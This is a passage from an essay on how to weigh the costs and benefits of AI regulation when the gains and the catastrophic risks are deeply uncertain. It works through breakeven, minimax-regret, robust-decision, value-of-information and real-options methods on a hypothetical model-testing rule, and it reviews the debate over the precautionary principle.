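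The same arithmetic gives a value for H. Avoiding a 1% risk of death for 340 million Americans is worth $34 trillion. On Goldman Sachs' forecast, a rule that lost 1% of AI's gain would cost $200 billion. Ignoring compliance costs, the rule would pay for itself if it lowered the risk from 1% to 0.994%. But nobody knows whether the risk is 1% or whether a given rule would lower it by that much, so this apparently overwhelming case for regulation has the same weakness as the campaign estimates that multiply trillions by a guess.

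*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines what a regulator can promise when it doesn't know how well safety research works. In the model, a developer divides its computing power between customers, stronger models and safety research. The regulator promises to keep the monthly chance of catastrophe under a ceiling. It also promises that no advance will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a rival country doesn't take the lead.

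Gan takes most of the numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the model, developers working at full speed need 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Without safety research, the final AI would be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so researchers have to halve the danger almost six times. If all computing power goes to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus the extra 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

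One workable plan is to spend the first 12 months only on safety and then follow the original development path. Computing power quadruples in a year, so developing stronger models then takes an eighth of it instead of half, leaving the rest for more safety research. The plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, and at that level it cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%. Customers get nothing until development is complete, and they lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. If safety research is as productive as assumed, 7.5 months of safety-only work is enough and the loss falls to 4.1%.

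In this model, s, the share of the gain lost, therefore depends on how well safety research works. A regulator with better evidence about that could keep the same promises at a third of the cost, even if it learned nothing new about AI's economic value. The 75% starting risk is unusually pessimistic, since surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. Gan finds that a lower starting risk doesn't change the productivity needed, as long as the ceiling falls in proportion, but the plan then prevents much less harm for the same loss to customers.

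### Why gains and harms rise together

An AI system that can design a new drug may also be able to design a poison, and one that finds security flaws for a software company could find them for a thief. Jones writes that the future with the largest gains in living standards is the one "most likely to pose existential risk". Acemoglu and Lensman include the same link in their formula, where damage is proportional to the new technology's quality.

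An assessment that takes G from one future and H from another can therefore be badly wrong. Suppose AI turns out either weak, with gains of $1,000 billion and harms of $60 billion, or strong, with both ten times as large. A hypothetical rule costs $2 billion to comply with, prevents a quarter of the harm and reduces the gain by 1%. The table shows the rule's net benefit.

| | Harm from weak AI ($60 billion) | Harm from strong AI ($600 billion) |
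|---|---|---|
| Gain from weak AI ($1,000 billion) | +$3 billion | +$138 billion |
| Gain from strong AI ($10,000 billion) | −$87 billion | +$48 billion |

The rule passes a cost-benefit test whether AI turns out to be weak or strong. It fails only if an analyst combines the gains of strong AI with the harms of weak AI. Combining the gains of weak AI with the harms of strong AI makes the rule look almost three times as good as it could be in either future.

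Analysts can easily pair estimates of AI's gains and harms that rest on different assumptions. The memo for California's business lobby compared Goldman Sachs' estimated gain of $400 billion a year with cybercrime losses projected from past reports. An advocate would make the reverse mistake by combining the Congressional Budget Office's small gain, which reflects applications already in use, with Jones's 1% risk of extinction. Tests that change one assumption at a time, like those in the British impact assessment, also produce mismatched pairs because they raise either the gain or the harm while holding the other constant.

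If harm is a fixed fraction of the gain, G, like the adoption rate earlier, changes how much a rule is worth but mostly not whether it is worth having. In the example, harm is 6% of the gain, so preventing a quarter of it saves 1.5% of G, which is more than the 1% lost. The rule passes under any forecast of G above $400 billion.

Ignoring correlation doesn't always bias the average. If the two futures are equally likely, the rule's expected net benefit is $25.5 billion, and an analyst who wrongly gives all four cells equal weight gets the same figure because the formula only adds and subtracts. But that analyst would report a range of −$87 billion to +$138 billion, when the true range is +$3 billion to +$48 billion, and might conclude that nobody can judge the rule. If the rule prevents a different share of harm in each future, the average will be wrong as well.

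Economists have assumed the link between AI's economic gains and its harms but haven't measured it. Harm might grow faster than the gains, which would strengthen the case for a rule if the gains turn out to be large. It might also grow more slowly, since stronger AI could help people defend themselves. Gan, for example, considers the possibility that better models make safety research more productive.

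Some harms also come from weak systems. A better version of the bad hiring tool mentioned earlier, for example, might reject fewer good applicants. For a rule on such software, the bottom-left cell would be a realistic future, because strong AI could bring large gains and less harm. But that cell would have to count only the gain from hiring software, which is a small part of the $10,000 billion. If that gain were a hundredth of the total, the rule would cost $1 billion in lost gains instead of $100 billion, and the cell would show a net benefit of $12 billion.

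## Methods for deciding when the gains are unknown

The economists' models give clear answers if the chance of harm and the size of the gain are known. Officials usually know neither, and experts disagree about which model, probabilities and values to use, a situation known as deep uncertainty. *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, describes this as a major blind spot of cost-benefit analysis and adds that decision science has no agreed way to handle uncertain catastrophes. Analysts have several partial methods, which are easier to compare when applied to the same hypothetical rule.

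### A three-month delay

Suppose AI will raise output in a $30 trillion economy by a fixed percentage, with the gain building evenly to that level over ten years. A proposed rule would require developers to test models before release. It would delay all of AI's gains by three months and lower the chance of a disaster that would cost $5 trillion.

The gain grows by a tenth of its full level each year, so running three months late costs a fortieth of that level each year, or a quarter of it over ten years:

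cost of delay ≈ 0.25 × eventual gain as a share of GDP × GDP

If the eventual gain is 1%, the delay costs $75 billion, and the rule breaks even if it cuts the chance of disaster by 1.5 percentage points. If the gain is 7%, the delay costs $525 billion, and the rule must cut that chance by 10.5 points to break even. Discounting at 3% would lower both costs by about 13%.

The delay stops costing anything once the gain has reached its full level, whereas a rule that permanently destroyed part of the gain would keep adding costs every year. The table compares the delay with a permanent loss of a tenth of the gain, without discounting. The figures in brackets show how much the rule would need to reduce the chance of disaster to break even.

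| Effect of the rule | Cost if the gain is 1% | Cost if the gain is 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Three-month delay | $75 billion (1.5 points) | $525 billion (10.5 points) |
| A tenth lost, after 10 years | $150 billion (3 points) | $1,050 billion (21 points) |
| A tenth lost, after 20 years | $450 billion (9 points) | $3,150 billion (63 points) |
| A tenth lost, after 30 years | $750 billion (15 points) | $5,250 billion (impossible) |

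In the bottom right-hand cell, the rule would fail the cost-benefit test even if it prevented an otherwise certain disaster. After thirty years, the permanent loss costs ten times as much as the delay, a bigger difference than the sevenfold gap between the two forecasts. The rest of the example assumes a delay.

### Breakeven analysis

The 1.5 and 10.5 points come from a breakeven analysis, as does the £42 million a year for the option that Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology preferred. This method requires an estimate of the rule's cost but not of how much harm the rule prevents. The analyst can also combine the two results by saying that the rule must cut the chance of disaster by 1.5 points for every 1% that AI will eventually add to output. Readers can then apply whichever forecast they believe.

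The Regulatory Review's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) urges US agencies to use this method more. Of 30 major rules that the White House budget office reviewed in fiscal year 2023, excluding those that only move federal money between groups, 36.7% lacked figures for costs, benefits or both. The missing figures are mostly for benefits. In one study of education rules, 71% of impact assessments put a dollar value on costs and 4% put one on benefits. The article advises against giving a precise number for one side and a description for the other. It cites a 2015 Food and Drug Administration rule on preventing food contamination. The agency calculated how much illness the rule would have to prevent to justify its costs, because outbreaks are too sporadic to forecast how much it would actually prevent.

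Courts also expect agencies to try to estimate a rule's effects. When the Securities and Exchange Commission said it couldn't reliably estimate the cost of a rule on mutual fund governance, a federal appeals court ruled that it still had to make its best estimate, even if that meant having to "hazard a guess". The same court later accepted an unquantified benefit in the case about preventing financial crises, but that agency had explained why it couldn't produce a figure.

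Breakeven analysis is better at rejecting rules than at approving them. A rule can't remove more than all of a risk, so if the chance of the $5 trillion disaster is only 1%, the invented rule fails under both forecasts. If the chance is 5%, the rule must remove 30% of the risk when the gain is 1%, and can't pass when the gain is 7%. If the chance is 20%, the rule must remove 7.5% of the risk under the low forecast and just over half under the high one. To approve the rule, an official still needs a view on how well testing works. Cass Sunstein, a strong advocate of the method, accepted when writing about financial regulation that it falls short of full cost-benefit analysis because important variables are missing.

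Some thresholds are easy to judge. Legal Planet's *Quantifying the Immeasurable* (2022) uses the example of a rule that is worth having only if saving a sea otter is worth at least $5,000. Most people can form an opinion about that because it depends on what they value. Whether testing would cut the chance of an AI disaster by 1.5 points is a question of fact, and few people can estimate the answer. Breaking the number into steps helps, because engineers can use evidence to debate each step more easily than the total. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a developer builds a model capable of causing the disaster, tests catch half of such models, and developers fix 60% of the ones they catch. The rule then cuts the risk by 3 points, so it passes with a 1% gain and fails with a 7% gain.

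### Scenario ranges and minimax regret

An analyst who has some idea of the possible futures can calculate the result in each. Suppose there are three, and the invented rule halves the chance of disaster in all of them.

Weak AI brings a 1% gain and a 2% chance of disaster. Strong AI brings a 7% gain, with a 2% chance of disaster if it is safe and a 30% chance if it is dangerous. The three scenarios leave out AI that is weak but very dangerous, because gains and harms tend to rise together as systems become more capable.

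The rule's net benefit ranges from a loss of $475 billion, if AI is strong and safe, to a gain of $225 billion, if AI is strong and dangerous. This range reflects the uncertainty, but an official can't use it alone to decide whether to adopt the rule. It also compares the rule only with doing nothing. Suppose a third option is a staged rule that immediately requires some tests and incident reports, which delay AI by half a month, and brings in the full three-month rule only if they reveal danger. Assume that the tests and reports reveal danger in four out of five cases where AI is dangerous and never raise a false alarm.

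Minimax regret is a way of choosing among options without probabilities. The regret of an option in a given future is how much worse it does than the best option for that future. The analyst finds the largest regret for each option and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Option | Weak AI | Strong, safe AI | Strong, dangerous AI | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | $225 billion |
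| Full rule | −$25 billion | −$475 billion | +$225 billion | $475 billion |
| Staged rule | −$12.5 billion | −$87.5 billion | +$92.5 billion | $132.5 billion |

The staged rule ranks first overall because it does badly in none of the three futures, although it isn't the best option in any of them. It forgoes little output if AI is safe and prevents most of the avoidable harm if AI is dangerous.

The method ignores probabilities, which is both its attraction and its main defect. A future that everyone thinks very unlikely counts as much as one that everyone expects, so the result depends on which futures the analyst lists. Adding a fourth future, with a 7% gain and a 60% chance of disaster, raises the largest regret for having no rule to $975 billion, while the figure for the full rule stays at $475 billion. Having no rule was better than the full rule before the addition and is worse after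 it, without any new evidence about AI. A campaigner could get either ranking by adding or removing that one future. The staged rule comes out best both times, which is some reassurance, but a different list of options could change that too.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making, which RAND researchers developed for long-range planning, tests options against hundreds or thousands of futures instead of three. It aims to find options that do tolerably well in most of them and to learn which conditions make each option fail. An analyst would simultaneously vary the size of the gain, the starting risk, the cost of a disaster and the effectiveness of testing, then look for patterns among the failures.

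In the small example, suppose officials regard any regret above $150 billion as intolerable. Having no rule fails if AI is strong and dangerous, the full rule fails if AI is strong and safe, and the staged rule passes in every future. The analyst then looks for assumptions that would make the staged rule fail. Its regret exceeds the limit if tests catch dangerous AI less than 72% of the time, or if they raise a false alarm about strong, safe AI more than 13% of the time. If they catch dangerous AI less than 39% of the time, having no rule would be better than the staged rule even in the dangerous future.

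Analysts can add probabilities at the end. If weak AI and strong, safe AI are equally likely, the best option on average depends on the chance of the dangerous future. Having no rule is best below about 35%, the staged rule is best between 35% and 60%, and the full rule is best above 60%. People who disagree about the chance can then see whether their disagreement affects which rule to choose. For example, someone who says 40% and someone who says 55% should both support the staged rule.

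These results depend on a model of how the rule affects AI and on the range the analyst sets for each assumption. If the model omits a danger, none of the thousands of runs will include it. The $150 billion tolerance is also a political choice. At $100 billion, every option in the example would fail, leaving the analyst with nothing to recommend. The method also takes far more work than a breakeven calculation, and the extra work would be hard to justify for a rule that costs $20 million.

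### What better evidence would be worth

In economics, the value of information is the most an official should pay for more evidence before making a decision. It equals the average result of deciding with the evidence minus the average result of deciding without it.

Suppose the three futures are equally likely. Without more evidence, having no rule is the best choice on average, with a value of zero. If a perfect study could reveal in advance whether AI would be dangerous, officials would adopt the full rule only in the dangerous future and gain $225 billion. That future has a one in three chance, so the study is worth $75 billion. A perfect forecast of the economic gain would be worth much less, about $1.7 billion. If it showed that AI would be weak, officials would still adopt no rule. If it showed that AI would be strong, they would adopt the staged rule, which gains an average of only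 $2.5 billion across the safe and dangerous futures.

This result depends on the invented numbers. If the gain in the dangerous future could be 15% instead of 7%, the three-month delay would cost $1,125 billion, the rule would no longer be worth having there, and a forecast that could tell the two apart would be valuable. In this example, the forecast matters when it could put the gain above 10%, where the full rule costs more than it is worth even against a 30% risk. Agencies could do this calculation before commissioning research, and they would sometimes find that another growth forecast is not worth paying for.

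The staged rule's early tests cost an average of $62.5 billion in delay and provide information worth $60 billion, so the rule is not quite worth having. It would be worth having if developers could run the tests during training without causing any delay.

This method requires a probability for each future and an estimate of how reliable the evidence will be, which analysts rarely have. They also need to know where the evidence comes from. If harms appear only when people use AI, as in Gans's model, delaying a product also delays the evidence.

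### Rules that can change

Evidence that arrives after a decision is useful only if officials can still act on it. Real options analysis estimates the value of being able to wait, expand, revise or abandon a decision as evidence arrives, which depends on how hard the decision is to undo. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions* objected that a 2023 draft of the US government's cost-benefit manual proposed the technique only for some situations, such as rules on exhaustible resources or endangered species. The center wanted agencies to use it widely and to consider how easily they could revoke a rule, how uncertain its effects were and what they would gain by postponing it. The 2003 manual, which is back in force, also allows agencies to count the value of delaying a decision when time will reduce uncertainty.

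Opponents of AI laws have concluded that governments should wait. *The Value of Waiting*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, accepts that technology moves faster than law but denies that lawmakers should hurry to close the gap. It argues that it is valuable to see where problems arise with a new technology, because a premature law may address the wrong ones.

Whether waiting is better depends on how much of the harm would occur in the meantime. Suppose officials put the chance of strong, dangerous AI at 70% and split the rest evenly between the other two futures. Adopting the full rule now gives an average gain of $82.5 billion. Suppose also that conclusive evidence will arrive in two years. Waiting for it keeps officials from adopting a rule they would regret, which is worth $75 billion on average. But if a share w of the harm would occur within those two years, waiting forgoes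 $525 billion × w of prevented harm. So waiting is better only if w is below one-seventh. That may be true for bias in hiring software, but probably not for a model that could help someone start a pandemic.

Real options theory would also predict that AI developers and governments would be cautious, since building a dangerous system is hard to undo. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, observes that the United States and China are speeding up instead, despite acknowledging that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Tan models this as a race in which each side fears that the other will move first, so the gains from waiting largely disappear. In that case, a government that postpones its rules to keep its options open may lose those options anyway as the race continues.

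Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, propose a middle course in which governments avoid overregulating in the short term but build the ability to regulate well later, by gathering better information and giving regulators the authority they would need. They think this ability takes so long to build that if governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed." Like the staged rule, the proposal depends on early warning. It also depends on governments using the new authority at the right time, and lobbying could push them to act too soon or too late.

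Legislators can build options into a law in several ways. A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless they renew it. This works for rules with continuing costs, such as annual audits, but it would recover none of the cost of the invented rule, which comes from one early delay. Firms may also do the minimum until the rule expires. A threshold applies a duty only to models above some level of computing power, sales or tested ability, which spares small firms. It fails if the measure stops tracking danger, for example if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing power. Phased duties begin with a low-cost requirement, such as incident reports, and add testing later, but the later phases may never start. EU institutions agreed to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties before those duties had produced any evidence.

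All three make the rules less predictable, and firms that expect rules to change may put off investing, as Brennan and colleagues argued for Australia. A government can reduce this problem by announcing beforehand what evidence would lead it to tighten or relax a rule. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* quotes the 2023 draft manual's advice to have the rule itself collect the missing data, which would help with this.

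### The dispute over precaution

When nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster, some scholars would favour safety from the start. In a Harvard working paper, *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Gibson and Tang (2025) think policymakers should err on the side of caution because the harm could be "near-existential" and standard cost-benefit analysis doesn't easily handle proposals involving such harm. They would treat the rules as an investment that policymakers can delay, expand, revise or abandon, and would monitor the effects and reopen decisions when evidence arrives.

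Starting with a strict rule and relaxing it later costs money. If officials adopted the invented rule and dropped it after a month because tests had found nothing, the delay would have cost $25 billion with a 1% gain or $175 billion with a 7% gain. That is a low price for protection if the risk is several percentage points and a high one if the risk is a hundredth of a percentage point. Gibson and Tang's approach gives officials a reason to start cautiously but doesn't settle how cautious to be.

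A legal argument for acting against AI risk doesn't require the gains to be smaller than the harm. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that the precautionary principle now covers AI and, together with the human right to life, obliges states to act against the risk of extinction. They take the principle from the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment. Under it, when damage may be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures".

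Cost-effectiveness analysis finds the cheapest way to reach a goal, not whether the goal is worth its cost. Suppose a one-month delay would halve the chance of disaster just as well as a three-month delay. The one-month delay is more cost-effective, and choosing it doesn't require comparing its cost, whether $25 billion or $175 billion, with the harm it prevents. The choice therefore doesn't depend on the size of AI's gain, G. But G still matters when the government sets the goal. If it aims to halve the risk, it needs a reason not to aim for a 90% cut that requires a two-year delay, and the obvious reason is that two years of AI are worth too much.

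Druzin and colleagues also discuss a stronger version, which would shift the burden of proof to developers and bar them from selling a model until they fully understood its possible harms. They argue that this is logical because developers hold most of the information, but they concede that it lacks sufficient international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to read such a reversal into a treaty between Argentina and Uruguay. Developers' hold on the information is a good reason to make them test and disclose, but a much weaker reason to demand full understanding, which nobody has of today's models. If the demand held AI back for a year, it would cost $300 billion with a 1% gain or $2.1 trillion with a 7% gain. To break even, it would have to cut the chance of the $5 trillion disaster by 6 or 42 percentage points, respectively.

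The legal status of the precautionary principle is also disputed. The World Trade Organization's appeals body said in 1998 that the principle still lacked an authoritative formulation outside environmental law. On the narrower reading, it allows a government to act on the views of a credible minority of scientists but doesn't require it to.

The law professor John McGinnis, whose objections Druzin and colleagues quote, sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk now. He argues that AI's benefits are certain and substantial, that experts don't agree that the risk exists, and that regulators will know more later. He adds that strong versions of precaution ignore the benefits that rules prevent, which may save lives. That last point is sound, because a three-month delay to a medicine discovered with AI could kill people, and an assessment should count those deaths.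 *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* makes a similar point by treating regulation as a kind of technology, with reduced risk as its benefit and new harms as its side effects.

The argument that the gains are certain and the harms speculative is less convincing, because forecasts of the gains differ more than tenfold and a rule that delays AI gives up only a few months of them. Regulators can also decide without agreement among experts. If the credible estimates of the chance of disaster all fell below 1.5%, the invented rule would fail without any argument about precaution. If many experts put the chance near 10%, the risk would remain even though others disagreed. Waiting until regulators know more is good advice only if they learn it before the harm occurs. Small island states made this point in the 1991 climate negotiations, when they said of conclusive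 proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

*Rules for Robots*, by James Broughel, an economist at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, proposes a more procedural approach. Broughel criticises "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rulemaking, in which officials adopt solutions before they understand the problem or know that one exists. He wants regulators and legislators to demonstrate a problem, define the outcome they want, and then list and rank alternative solutions. His alternatives include doing nothing, relying on existing law, using voluntary industry standards and removing old rules. He warns that licensing AI products would shut out small firms and open-source developers.

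The advice to list alternatives is excellent, as the staged rule shows, because an analyst who compared only the full rule with no rule would have missed it. The first step, in which Broughel wants evidence that a problem is severe or systemic instead of a few anecdotes, is harder to apply to catastrophes. A new kind of AI catastrophe has no track record, so a strict reading would rule out every measure against it. Test results and near misses could serve as evidence instead. Broughel does accept that existential risks deserve careful evaluation and may need more aggressive solutions once the danger proves large enough.

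The economist Martin Weitzman made a fundamental argument for precaution in a 2009 paper about climate change. If the chance of a disaster falls too slowly as its size grows, the expected loss has no upper limit, and the largest and least understood disasters dominate the calculation. The table illustrates this with three sizes of disaster, where the chance falls tenfold at each step in one case and fivefold in the other.

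| Size of disaster | Chance (tenfold fall) | Expected loss | Chance (fivefold fall) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | 1% | $50 billion | 1% | $50 billion |
| $50 trillion | 0.1% | $50 billion | 0.2% | $100 billion |
| $500 trillion | 0.01% | $50 billion | 0.04% | $200 billion |
| Total | | $150 billion | | $350 billion |

Suppose the invented rule halves each of these chances. If AI's economic gain is 1%, the rule costs $75 billion. Counting only the $5 trillion disaster, it prevents $25 billion of harm, which is less than it costs. Counting all three disasters, it breaks even in the tenfold case and prevents $100 billion more harm than it costs in the fivefold case. An analyst could not determine from any data whether the chance of a $500 trillion disaster is 0.01% or 0.04%, yet that difference decides whether the rule only breaks even or is clearly worth having. If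 the gain is 7%, the rule costs more than the harm it prevents in every case.

William Nordhaus, who built one of the standard economic models of climate change, replied that the unlimited loss requires special assumptions, among them that people would pay any amount to avoid the worst outcomes. Reasoning from an unlimited loss can also justify almost anything. Broughel warns against "Pascal's mugging", in which someone wins an argument by citing a tiny probability of an enormous loss or gain. An opponent of the rule could do the same by citing a small chance that three months without better AI would let a pandemic get out of control.

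Weitzman's argument is still a useful warning against analysis that leaves out the most extreme disasters. Sunstein reaches a similar position for different reasons. He rejects strong precaution because regulating and not regulating both carry risks, so a rule against taking risks would forbid every option. But Druzin and colleagues point out that he supports an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for cases where the worst outcome is catastrophic and nobody can assign it a probability. In those cases, he accepts a large margin of safety and asks regulators to achieve it by the cheapest means. The size of the margin remains a matter of judgment, and the people deciding it ought to see what it costs.

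### What an official assessment should print

The 2003 US manual already requires most of what a good assessment of an AI rule needs. Agencies must present a formal analysis of uncertainty for any rule with annual effects of $1 billion or more. They must also carry out a breakeven analysis when effects they can't quantify are likely to matter. The invented rule would trigger both requirements. However, agencies often fall short of them, and a single total is easier to quote.

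For the invented rule, the summary page should show the net benefit of each option in each matched future, as in the regret table, with the assumed gain and chance of disaster at the top of each column. It should include an average only if the agency is prepared to defend the probabilities behind it. Below the table, the page should state the breakeven condition of 1.5 points for every 1% of eventual gain, and whether the agency thinks testing can meet it, and why.

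Analysts should also report results at more than one discount rate. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, criticises the 2023 draft manual for "false precision" in proposing a single default rate of 1.7%, and suggests 3%, with 2% and either 4% or 5% as alternatives. If the $5 trillion disaster would strike in twenty years, the invented rule with a 1% gain must cut the disaster's probability by 2.0 percentage points at a 2% rate, 2.3 at 3% and 3.1 at 5%.

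Unmonetised effects should appear in the same table as the totals, with a note of which way each one pushes the result. For this rule they might include patients who wait longer for a new medicine, customers who trust tested models more, and regulators who learn how dangerous models behave. An agency that can't put a value on what regulators learn can still say how large that value would have to be to change the decision. On fairness, Cordes similarly advises agencies to show who gains and who loses separately from the overall total, and to leave the weighting to decision-makers.

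Finally, the assessment should set a date for checking the forecast and name the measurements that officials will use. *Regulation in an Uncertain World*, a 2012 White House speech, recommended designing rules so that agencies could evaluate them while in force, and using randomised trials to narrow the range of costs and benefits before proposing a rule. A regulator could run a trial for hiring software by phasing in a duty for randomly chosen employers and comparing their use of AI with that of the others. Frontier models have too few developers for a trial, but a regulator can record how many days testing added to each release, how many dangerous abilities the tests found and how many they missed. Two years of those records would show whether the delay was really three months, and whether the tests came close to the 39% detection rate below which the staged rule is worse than no rule.
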